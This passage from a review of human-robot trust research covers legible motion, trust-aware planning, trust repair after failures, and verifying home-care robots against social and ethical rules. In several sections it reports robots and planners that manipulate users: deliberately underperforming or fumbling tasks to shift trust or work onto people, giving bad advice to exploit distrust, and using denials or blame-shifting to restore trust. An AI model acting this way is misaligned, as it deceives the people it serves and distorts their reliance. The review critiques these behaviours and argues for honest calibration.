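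*L*(*t*) = P(true goal | movement up to time *t*, setting),

the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's real goal after watching it so far. To score a whole movement, they average this probability over time and give the early moments more weight, because recognising the goal late is of little use.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a wine glass that stands beside a plastic cup. If the arm moves straight between them, the owner may still see a 50% chance that it is going for the glass when it is halfway there. If it swings out to the glass's side from the start, the owner may be 90% sure by the same point, with time to stop it. But most people would not expect an arm to reach for a glass this way, so the wide swing may be less predictable to an owner who already knew the goal. Pagliarani and colleagues accept this trade-off and advise designers to use lights or sounds only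 for what movement leaves unclear.

They suggest measuring predictability by collecting movements that people demonstrate or approve for a task, then checking how probable the robot's movement would be among them. They report no experiment of their own. Legible movement shows what a robot is trying to do, but not whether it will succeed. It helps an owner who already doubts the robot's ability to handle glass, but it doesn't warn an owner who has no such doubts.

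### Planning around the user's trust

A robot can choose the order of its actions so that people learn what they need by watching, instead of being told directly. The planner that Chen and colleagues built for the table-clearing arm treats the person's trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7. It lowers its estimate of that number if the person steps in, raises it after a success, and lowers it after a failure, by more if trust was high. It then picks the sequence of actions with the best expected total score, accounting for how each action will affect the person's later choices.

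The trust-aware planner was tested with 201 people online and 20 in a room with a real arm. It usually had the arm clear the bottles first, when people had nothing to lose by letting it try, and the glass last. A simpler program that did not account for trust had the arm take the glass first. With the trust-aware planner, people stopped the arm at the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person, and the teams scored significantly higher. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two programs, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

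However, the arm never failed in these tests, so any method that made people step in less would have improved the score. Chen and colleagues only simulated the harder case, in which the arm would probably drop the glass. When the arm could not fail on purpose, their planner sent it to the glass first, while people were still wary enough to stop it. In the simulation described earlier, the planner had the arm fumble bottles on purpose to lower people's trust. That might save the glass, but it would wrongly teach people that the arm was bad with bottles. An honest demonstration would show that the arm struggles with glasses, perhaps by letting it try a cheap tumbler over a cushion.

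*Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a later study of a similar planner, is more encouraging. It reports that both performance and trust rose when the person and the robot learned about each other's intentions and abilities.

The serious objection to such planners is that a robot with a model of someone's trust can also exploit it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, describe a robot that can carry two plates but brings one, so that its user concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the rest. This deception can emerge without anyone programming it when the robot's objective favors less work and its planner assumes that the person takes its actions at face value. In one of their worked examples, a trusting person scores 2, half of what a wary person would get, while the robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8.

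They also tested a version on ten volunteers, who helped a program balance a simulated pole. The program sometimes unbalanced the pole deliberately to make the volunteers do more of the work. The volunteers did more, and they wrongly concluded that the program's objective was not to keep the pole upright. Yet they said they understood its objective about as well as that of a program that always helped. Losey and Sadigh had a decent purpose, since patients in rehabilitation can come to depend on a robot that helps too much. But people who are misled and feel well informed cannot object to being misled, whatever the purpose.

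In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) found similar behaviour in a simulated search for threats, where a robot advised a person whether to wear protective gear. When the robot's planner assumed that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised, it deliberately gave bad advice. They remedied this by adding a bonus to the robot's score whenever it gained trust, with a larger bonus early in the mission. This works in their model because trust rises only when the advice turns out to be right. Real people also trust robots for worse reasons, and a planner rewarded for gaining trust would have an incentive to use those too.

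### Faces, voices and names

A robot's appearance can raise trust without any evidence of ability. Pagliarani and colleagues cite research in which cuter robot faces seemed more trustworthy, and a caregiving study in which one brief encounter with a soft gripper increased people's trust in robots. A soft gripper can still press too hard or drop things. A human-like robot, with a head and two hands, looks as if it could do whatever a person can. Pagliarani and colleagues note that companies are using expressive faces, plush surfaces and selected videos to sell home robots before buyers have seen what the machines can do.

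A friendly appearance can help people who expect too little of a robot. They avoid it, so they never find out that they were wrong. If a gentler-looking arm persuades a nervous owner to let it try the plastic cups, the owner gains some evidence of what it can do. But the same looks will also reassure the owner about the wine glass, whether or not the arm can handle it.

A confident voice probably also makes people more willing to accept a robot's answers without making their judgments more accurate, although the closest evidence comes from AI systems without bodies. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes a study in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the answers, but no more accurate. If this also holds for robots, a company could win more acceptance by removing the hedges without improving the answers.

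Buyers see a product's name even earlier. Tesla gave the name Autopilot to a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, and a buyer could easily assume that it does more. The guide robot at Georgia Tech was labeled with a job title, and the robot at Harvard was disguised as a delivery company's. Neither experiment tested the effect of a name alone, so it is hard to say how much a name contributes to trust.

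### Better decisions or higher scores?

Sorting the studies of robots and simulated robots by what people had to decide shows which ones tested decisions and which only measured attitudes.

| Method | What people decided | What changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical situations (Huang and colleagues) | Whether they would take over from a simulated car | They distinguished the worse driver from the better one | They only rated what they would do |
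| Trust-aware planning (Chen and colleagues) | Whether to stop the arm | They stopped it needlessly less often | The arm never failed |
| Success rates and failure descriptions (Sheidlower and colleagues) | Nothing | They felt better informed, and more comfortable when rates were high | No test of reliance |
| A soft gripper (cited by Pagliarani and colleagues) | Nothing | Their trust rose | No link to ability |

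The evidence for improved judgement is strongest for critical situations, because people in that experiment had to tell a better robot from a worse one. In both that experiment and Chen and colleagues' tests, the effect appeared in what people did or said they would do, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. A company that relied on customer surveys could easily discard a method that worked and keep one that only made its robot more likeable.

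A convincing test would use a robot that is good at some tasks and bad at others, give people something to lose, and count both how often they let the robot fail and how often they stopped it when it would have succeeded. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a practical setting for this test, a structured first session in which owners see a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. Holding the session early makes sense because Chen and colleagues found that early successes changed trust more than later ones. A company could have the robot handle plastic cups first and then cheap glasses, in good and bad light. It would have to choose these demonstrations from a long series of tests, because a few successes are weak evidence that a robot is reliable.

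## What happens to trust after a robot fails?

Even an owner who was carefully introduced to the home robot may one day find it beside a broken glass. They will probably trust it less afterwards, and often they should. It is harder to say how much less, and whether an apology from the robot should make any difference. Researchers use *trust repair* to mean anything a robot or its operator says or does to restore trust after a failure.

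### A running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a tally of good and bad experiences. Two numbers, α and β, stand for the good and the bad, and the model predicts that

trust = α / (α + β).

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The starting values represent what the person expected beforehand. (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution, and this fraction is its mean.)

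Suppose an owner starts with α at 120 and β at 80, so trust is 0.60. In one illustration, Guo and Yang give each success a weight of 20 and each failure a weight of 50. The owner's trust then changes as follows.

| Event | α | β | Trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 120 | 80 | 0.600 | |
| Success | 140 | 80 | 0.636 | +0.036 |
| Success | 160 | 80 | 0.667 | +0.030 |
| Failure | 160 | 130 | 0.552 | −0.115 |
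| Success | 180 | 130 | 0.581 | +0.029 |
| Success | 200 | 130 | 0.606 | +0.025 |

The owner needs three more successes, or five in all, to get back to 0.667. As the owner gains experience, each new outcome changes their trust less. If the owner had seen 90 successes and ten failures, another failure would lower their trust by only about 0.015. That makes sense as long as the robot stays the same, which is an assumption built into the model. If a software update made the robot worse, an experienced owner would be slow to notice.

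Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each worked through 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance mission with four drones and rated their trust after every round. Its predictions were off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two older models. The model did not fit some people whose trust swung widely, or four people who almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did.

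### Do failures cost more trust than successes earn?

Researchers often say that people lose trust faster than they build it. In an early source for this claim, a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Their trust rose mildly while a pump worked and fell sharply at each of its two faults.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, looked for the same pattern when failures were common. Their 75 participants used a software decision aid, not a robot. They picked which of two pictures they had seen before, first alone and then with advice that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. On a 100-point scale, correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

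Trust does fall more after a failure than it rises after a success, but this does not show that people are unfair to machines. In Guo and Yang's model, even someone who gives successes and failures equal weight loses more trust from a failure than they gain from a success whenever their trust is above one half. At a trust of 0.667, the loss is twice the gain, because a failure is more surprising than a success and so more informative. Likewise, if software is right four times in five and a person's trust in it stays level over a long run, each failure must lower trust four times as much as each success raises it, because there are four times as many successes.

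Where trust settles is a better test of bias. In the model, a robot with success rate *r* eventually earns a trust of

*r* × *w*ₛ / (*r* × *w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) × *w*f),

where *w*ₛ and *w*f are the weights of a success and a failure. With equal weights, trust settles at *r*, which is perfect calibration. With weights of 20 and 50, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.78. Guo and Yang found that most of their participants did give failures more weight. In the picture task, final trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 for software that was right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time.

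Both results suggest that people end up trusting machines somewhat too little, but neither proves it, because a rating of 74 on a scale that ends at "I trust it completely" is not a prediction of 74 successes in 100. Simulations that assume the answer cannot settle the question either. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026), for example, sets trust to fall faster than it rises.

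Yang and colleagues also found a clearer mistake in how people adjust their trust. When people had first picked the right picture, wrong advice lowered their trust in the software by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it, though the advice was equally bad in both cases. An owner who makes the same mistake will be too forgiving of near misses. If the robot drops a glass that happens to land on a cushion, the drop is as much evidence about its grip as if the glass had shattered.

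### Robots that notice their own mistakes

A robot that recognises its own failure may lose less trust. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, tested this with 54 people, who each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot placed four pieces in each puzzle and the person placed three. The first puzzle went smoothly, and the researchers made the robot fail in the second, fourth and sixth.

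The robot failed in one of three ways: it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram should go, or failed to close its gripper and carried nothing to the board. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once. The robot showed everyone three levels of awareness, one after each failure. With no awareness, it carried on as if nothing had happened. With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix any problems. With full awareness, it named the fault, apologised and corrected the misplaced or missing piece itself.

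Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure, and perceived intelligence fell from 4.67 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. The paper's abstract reports that both ratings fell less when the same failure recurred than when failures varied, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant. Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent than repeated ones did after the second failure, but not after the third. One group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

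Awareness had a clearer effect. After the misplaced piece and the empty gripper, people trusted the robot more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it showed none, and the two levels did not differ significantly. Results for perceived intelligence were similar, except that the effect of partial awareness after the misplaced piece was just short of significant. After the freeze, awareness made no significant difference to either rating. Participants considered the freeze the mildest failure, and some took it for processing time. Trust also fell further when the previous failure had been mild.

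People have good reason to prefer a robot that notices its mistakes, since one that cannot detect an empty gripper should not work alone. One participant wrote that the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong", a confusion the robot would have prevented by reporting its mistake. But every robot that noticed its mistakes also apologised, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Participants also had to keep working with the robot whatever they thought of it, so their ratings cannot show whether they would have relied more on one that noticed its mistakes.

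### Four messages after a failed delivery

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, did let people choose. Participants in an online simulation of a hospital had to get medicines to patients' rooms. In each of 60 trials, they either sent a robot to make the delivery on its own or drove it there by remote control, and then did a counting task. On its own, the robot succeeded 75% of the time. After each failure it gave one of four kinds of message:

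- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a member of staff had cleaned the lens
- an apology with a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, such as that nobody had been there to receive the delivery.

The researchers analysed the choices of 16 people with a model in which trust is either high or low. They could not observe trust directly, so they estimated it from people's choices and what had just happened. When trust was high, people sent the robot alone on every delivery to a single room and on 91% of deliveries to several rooms, compared with 51% and 46% when trust was low.

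The first two columns of figures below are the model's estimates of how trust changed after each event. The last two combine these estimates with the figures for single-room deliveries to show how often people would send the next robot alone.

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Sends next robot alone (trust was high) | Sends next robot alone (trust was low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
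| Success | 100% | 21% | 100% | 61% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% | 92% | 51% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% | 87% | 56% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% | 84% | 53% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% | 94% | 51% |

Denial best preserved high trust, and the long explanation best rebuilt low trust, though a single successful delivery rebuilt it about twice as often as the explanation did. The differences between messages are uncertain. Even if all 16 people had sent the robot alone every time, they would have seen only about 240 failures in total, or about 60 per message if the messages were equally common. The robot also gave a message after every failure, so the study cannot show whether any message was better than none.

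More fundamentally, these participants were better off not trusting the robot. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and a delivery by remote control earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100, or 12.5 points, less than half what remote control earned. By the threshold rule given earlier, sending it alone was the better choice only if it succeeded more than (100 + 30) / (100 + 50), or about 87%, of the time.

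On points alone, people who lost trust and took the controls made the right decision, and every message that kept them from doing so lowered their score by 17.5 points per delivery. Driving the robot took effort that the scoring ignored, though, so some people may have had a fair reason not to take over. Mangalindan and colleagues recommend against denials that falsely shift blame. But some of their explanations and apologies also misled people, because they included a promise that the fault would not recur, and the fleet kept failing a quarter of the time.

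### Broken promises and third mistakes

Promising to improve is risky for a robot that has not improved. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) showed people a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its other signals. Trust fell significantly when the robot made a promise and broke it, compared with when it offered only a general apology. This reaction seems reasonable, since a broken promise is evidence about how reliable the robot's next promise will be, as well as about its ability.

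Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry* (2023). Esterwood concluded that a robot should master a task before anyone tries to repair trust in it. He also warned that a robot able to do better after a mistake may never get the chance. Robert noted that workers may bypass a robot they distrust and perform worse as a result.

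Even a first repair may achieve little. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared a repair strategy with no repair. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that the strategies had a statistically significant effect, but one that Esterwood called too small to be "practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood and Robert (2023) suggest in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* that results may vary partly because people disagree about what kind of mind a robot has. An apology might mean more to someone who thinks the robot can feel regret.

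Some single studies find larger effects. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, delivering materials and gathering information. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Before it did anything else, people regained 44% of their lost trust on the delivery task and 38% on the information task. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, which is reasonable because an apology is communication. Ratings of its competence also partly recovered, although the apology gave no evidence of competence.

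### When is repair justified?

Most of these studies count a repair as a success if trust goes back up. Guo and Yang similarly suggest that a home robot could try to regain its owner's trust when it detects an unexpected drop. But the drop may be justified, or it may be justified for one task and not for another.

Suppose again that the home robot succeeds with 98 in 100 cups and 72 in 100 wine glasses. Its owner expects it to succeed with 95 in 100 of either, until it breaks a glass. The table shows how the owner's expectations might then change, depending on what the robot says.

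| | Cups | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's real success rate | 98 | 72 |
| Owner's expectation before the failure | 95 | 95 |
| After the failure | 70 | 70 |
| After an apology that fully restores trust | 95 | 95 |
| After learning that the camera often misreads clear glass | 95 | 70 |

The apology corrects the owner's new mistake about cups but brings back the old one about glasses, which leads to broken glass. The accurate explanation of the fault corrects the mistake about cups without bringing back the one about glasses. Yet the apology would score higher in a survey that asked only about trust in the robot as a whole, because average trust is 95 after the apology and 82.5 after the explanation.

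The explanation that best restores trust after a failure may not be the true one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation study by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A company that chose its robots' messages by their effect on trust would therefore have them blame outside factors. People seem to dislike some evasions, since denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), but that discomfort may not stop them from sending the robot again.

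Even a truthful excuse can restore too much trust. A delivery robot is not at fault if it fails because the patient's room was empty, but a nurse deciding whether to send it again needs to know how often medicines fail to arrive for any reason. If rooms are often empty, she should rely on the robot less. The cause of a failure should change her reliance only as far as it helps her predict whether the failure will happen again.

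Failures that result from a deliberate choice need a different remedy. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness, whereas explaining a choice repaired only people's view of the partner's ability, not of its benevolence or integrity. That seems right, because someone who learns that a care company set its robot to call for help less often has no reason to expect better until the company changes the setting.

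Compensation can justify more reliance even if the robot has not improved, because it reduces what the owner loses. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective way to repair trust after repeated violations. If the company actually pays for broken glasses, the owner can sensibly accept a lower success rate. Payment does not make a lower success rate acceptable when a failure could injure a child's eye.

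Trust repair is justified when people trust a robot less than its ability in that task deserves and the message that corrects them is true. A company that says it has fixed a fault should have tested the fix. If the robot used to fail once in 20 attempts, it would need 59 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now lower. When the robot is still poor at the task, there are better options than repair. Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that a team needs only enough trust for the job at hand, and that the right response may be to lower people's trust or to give them more control over the robot.

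Researchers could test whether a message improves calibration by repairing the fault in half of the robots and leaving it in the other half. In each half, some robots would give an accurate account of their condition, some would give a standard apology and some would say nothing. Participants would then choose, with something to lose, whether to rely on the robot for the task it had failed and for others it does well. An accurate account should increase reliance on the repaired robots and reduce it on the faulty ones. An apology that increased reliance equally on both would not be helping people judge which robots to rely on.

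The choice of measure matters because people's ratings of a robot can contradict their behaviour. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people's behaviour in a game showed more trust in a robot with a modern synthetic voice than in one with the default voice, but their questionnaires showed the opposite. The test should also run long enough after the message for people to see the robot succeed or fail again, since a false reassurance may look harmless until the robot's next failure.

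## How can a robot be shown to follow social, legal and ethical norms?

A robot can do its job well and still treat people badly, for instance by filming them while they dress or phoning for help after they have asked it not to. Success rates do not measure this, and an apology or explanation comes only after the harm. Some engineers therefore try to show in advance that a robot will respect the norms of the place where it works. They write the norms as precise instructions called *SLEEC rules* (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) and check whether the robot's software follows them.

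Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a five-stage process for building a robot that follows such norms. Developers list what the robot can do, draw up rules with the people it will affect, check the rules for faults, build them into the robot, and verify that the robot obeys them. A problem at any stage may send them back to an earlier one. If they cannot complete a stage, they should not deploy the robot, and Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the deployment in that case as a good result.

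Their running example is ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for someone with mild physical and cognitive impairments. It has wheels and an arm, helps its user cook a simple pasta dish, and calls for help if it detects a fall or a fire. The developers chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

### From a principle to a rule

The list of capabilities matters because some capabilities create concerns and others are needed to meet a duty. For example, a camera that can detect a fall also films visitors, and a robot that can tell when someone has fallen needs a way to call for help. The list includes *events*, such as a smoke alarm or a phone call, and *measures*, which are facts the robot can check, such as whether the user is busy.

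Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, engineers and users then choose the principles that apply, such as respect for autonomy. A robot cannot measure autonomy directly, so they pick a *proxy*, something it can check instead. For ALMI, the proxy is the person's assent to a call for help, which the robot checks by voice recognition.

The group writes each rule in a fixed form. *When* an event happens, *then* the robot must respond, usually within a time limit, *unless* an exception holds, in which case it must do something else or nothing. Three of ALMI's rules, put into ordinary English, are:

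1. When it is mealtime, then tell the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case remind them later.
2. When the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
3. When a person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

A proxy leaves out part of the principle it stands for. The robot records only a person's answer, but autonomy also involves understanding the choice and being free to change one's mind. Someone who has just hit her head may say no without understanding the question, and ALMI's users already have some cognitive impairment. Calinescu and colleagues also point out that consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot's software makes decisions in fractions of a second, so somebody has to decide how long an answer stays valid.

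### A fire while someone refuses help

Each of these rules looks sensible alone, but the second and third can conflict. Suppose a woman falls while cooking and tells the robot not to call anyone, and then the smoke alarm sounds. If the ban on calling lasts *T* minutes and the alarm sounds *s* minutes into it, the robot must call by minute *s* + 2 but may not call before minute *T*. When

*s* + 2 < *T*,

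there is no permitted moment to call.

Calinescu and colleagues give *T* as 4 minutes in their list of rules but as 3 in their discussion of the conflict. The rest of this example uses 4 minutes. With that figure, the robot cannot obey both rules if the alarm sounds during the first two minutes of the ban. (With a three-minute ban, the conflict arises only in the first minute.) If the alarm sounds later in the ban, the robot can obey both rules, but only by waiting for the ban to end while the kitchen burns.

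Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. Another solution is to keep the ban at four minutes but exempt fires. The table shows what each version would allow.

| Version of the rules | Woman refuses help, no fire | Alarm sounds 30 seconds into the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Four-minute ban | Robot may not call for 4 minutes | Robot cannot obey both rules |
| One-minute ban | Robot may not call for 1 minute | Robot may call after another 30 seconds |
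| Four-minute ban, except in a fire | Robot may not call for 4 minutes | Robot may call at once |

Shortening the ban weakens the woman's refusal every time she falls, to solve a problem that arises only in a fire. The exemption protects her refusal in ordinary falls and allows a faster call in a fire, but a false alarm from burnt toast would also override her refusal immediately. The short ban might still be preferable to someone who worries that people refuse help out of embarrassment. Someone who puts autonomy first might let her refusal stand even in a fire, at least until the fire threatened the neighbours.

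Software can find the conflict, but it cannot decide how much weight a refusal should have against these dangers. Calinescu and colleagues adopt both solutions. Their revised rule has a one-minute ban, and their description of the finished robot lets the fire rule override it. Developers could also avoid much of the problem by giving the robot separate calls for an ambulance and the fire brigade. The woman could then refuse an ambulance without blocking a call to the fire brigade.

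Even the one-minute ban can stop the robot from calling in time if the alarm comes first. Rule 2 allows the robot to wait 90 seconds after the alarm before calling. If the woman falls and refuses help with 30 seconds left, the ban covers all the remaining time. Always calling as soon as the alarm sounds would avoid this, but the rule does not require it.

Rule 3 also has a worse fault: it forbids the robot from calling for help unless the person assents, which an unconscious person cannot do. The robot therefore could not call for help for the person who most needed it. Calinescu and colleagues' revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to tell whether someone is responsive, so the developers have to return to the first stage and teach it to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply.

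The revised rule still does not require the robot to ask again or to call once the ban is over. If the woman refused help and fainted five minutes later, she could lie there until morning without the robot breaking any of these three rules, unless its software registered the faint as a new fall. One of ALMI's other rules may cover this case, but the example shows that even a corrected rule can leave a person without help.

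### What a rule checker finds

Rule checkers translate rules into logic and search for situations that cause problems. One tool that Calinescu and colleagues describe compares rules in pairs, with a focus on timing. Another examines the whole set together for conflicts, redundant rules, rules too strict for the system to do its job, and gaps that permit unwanted behaviour.

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) tried the second tool on nine systems, including some that were only software, a robot that helps people dress and ALMI. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, helped write 233 rules. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the tool, which found the following problems.

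| Problem | Found in all nine systems | Found in ALMI (39 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that arise only in certain situations | 20 | 3 |
| Redundant rules | 8 | 0 |
| Rules that block the system's purpose | 2 | 0 |
| Gaps that permit unwanted behaviour | 38 | 1 |

The conflicts were hard for people to spot because each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 measures the system could check. The tool took less than a minute per system on a laptop. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a later description of the tool, explains that the tool also highlights the cause of each problem in a form people can read, so a lawyer or a nurse can help correct it.

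This is good evidence that careful people overlook faults in rules they have written themselves. It is weaker evidence that the tool leads to better rules than other methods, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the study, which had no comparison group. The tool also does not search for every kind of indirect conflict, so some may remain even when it finds none.

The tool can find a gap only if someone first thinks of the unwanted behaviour and enters it. People may disagree about whether the behaviour is unwanted. For example, the participants had to discuss whether a system should let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. They eventually dismissed six of the reported gaps as false alarms.

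### What a proof covers

Once developers are satisfied with the rules, they can use *model checking* to find out whether a robot's design obeys them. They first write a model of the design that describes the robot's possible states and how events move it between them. A program then explores every sequence of events the model allows and either shows that none breaks the rules or produces one that does.

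Testing can only sample what a robot might do, so even a long run of successes leaves some chance of failure. Model checking covers everything the robot can do in the model, including rare combinations that a tester might never think to try.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a version of ALMI that its engineers had mistakenly designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker found a sequence in which the person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot continues for three minutes, abandons the errand, and spends two more minutes confirming that the person agrees to a call before making it. This takes five minutes in total, which violates Rule 3's four-minute limit. A tester would have found this fault only by staging a fall during an errand.

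*Ethics and Trust*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2019 seminar, summarises a talk by Louise Dennis, a computer scientist who works on proofs about robots' ethical behaviour. She sorted these proofs into three kinds. The first establishes that a robot always picks the option that its built-in ethical theory ranks highest. The second is a sanity check, such as whether the robot always evacuates a house in a fire. The third examines particular scenarios and can take account of how likely each outcome is. The first kind is no evidence that the theory is good, since a robot with a terrible theory could pass. Sanity checks can expose such a theory, but only in the cases someone thinks to check.

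These proofs all apply to a model of the robot, and the real robot may differ from it. Some tools generate code directly from the model, which removes one source of error, but they cannot guarantee that the wheels will grip or the phone line will work. A proof that ALMI will place a call within four minutes also does not show that anyone will answer.

Researchers at the seminar therefore recommended combining methods. Clare Dixon described a project that used formal proof, simulation and experiments with real robots, and fed the results of each into the others. If kitchen trials showed that ALMI took 40 seconds to recognise an answer, not the 10 its designers had assumed, the designers could correct the model and run the proof again. Kerstin Eder, who also took part, noted that no single technique is adequate for a whole system.

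### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

Developers can also use *runtime enforcement*, in which software monitors a robot as it works and changes its actions when a rule requires it. This does not depend on predicting everything the robot might do, and developers can change the rules without rebuilding the robot.

Researchers have often not tested such systems. Suzanne Tolmeijer, who was surveying research on ethical machines, told the same seminar that half the papers she had selected did not properly evaluate the machine they described. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) did test software for a humanoid robot that would guide people with diabetes through exercises and meals at a rehabilitation centre.

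Nine rules govern the robot's behaviour. One forbids it to share a patient's data without consent and requires it to explain why. While the robot works, one part of the software turns its sensor readings into facts such as "the patient is not exercising". A second part looks up what the rules require, and a third sends the robot the corresponding tasks, which take priority over whatever it had planned.

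In interviews, four academics generally found the rules clear and correct but suggested changes. For example, one rule had the robot close the door before a training session if the patient cared about privacy. After the interviews, the robot also had to ask permission to keep the door open if the room was too warm. The reviewers disagreed about whether withholding data without consent protects autonomy or merely obeys the law. All four had published work on SLEEC rules, so they were well placed to find technical flaws, but no patients or nurses reviewed the rules.

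De Sanctis and colleagues then ran 750 tests with randomly chosen conditions, and the software responded as expected in every one. It added a delay of 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A robot moving at walking pace travels about ten centimetres in 76 milliseconds, which could matter for avoiding a collision but not for alerting a nurse. The delay grew with much larger, artificial rule sets but remained small for those of the size researchers have published.

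However, the researchers fed the software simulated conditions, so the tests did not show whether the robot could recognise a patient in pain. They also did not show whether the rules meant what a reader would expect. One rule concerns a patient who is not exercising. By default, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule then lists three exceptions in order:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, encourage them.
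- If the robot has already encouraged them, ask how they want to continue.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, suspend the session and alert a nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' software, an exception applies only if all the earlier ones also hold. The robot would therefore show the next exercise to a patient who finishes every repetition and then feels pain. Calinescu and colleagues define the notation so that any exception that holds replaces the default, so the same patient would get a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other software. But their tests judged each response by their own reading of the rules, so a perfect score could not show whether patients would be better off with the other reading.

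The trial on a real robot, a humanoid called ARI, demonstrated only one of the nine rules, the one about exercise. ARI's software did not yet enforce time limits such as the minute's rest. The trial showed that the enforcement software can control a real machine, but it offers little reassurance about a robot like ALMI, whose emergency rules are mostly time limits.

### Arguing for a whole deployment

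A robot can obey all its rules in a place where it should not be working. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which supplied the logic behind De Sanctis and colleagues' software, holds that a full ethical review of the whole system remains essential. One way to organise such a review is with an *assurance case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

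Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety. The British offshore oil industry formally adopted them after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes what assurance cases would need to cover for robots in three industries. For example, a railway robot must not stray onto parts of the line that are in use, and an underwater robot must cope with unpredictable surroundings without human oversight. The lack of established standards for autonomous robots makes approval harder.

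Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method from safety to ethics in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The main claim in their argument pattern is that using a system will be ethically acceptable, by which they mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. To support this claim, developers have to show that the system brings real benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly limit people's autonomy, and that its benefits and burdens are fairly distributed. They also have to be open about the evidence.

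Porter and colleagues work through the example of an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station. The table shows some of the effects they consider and the conditions people might set before accepting the service.

| Group | Possible benefits | Possible burdens | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | Guarantees about personal data |
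| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming, pressure to change their habits | Public air-quality figures, further consultation |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | Retraining or other jobs |

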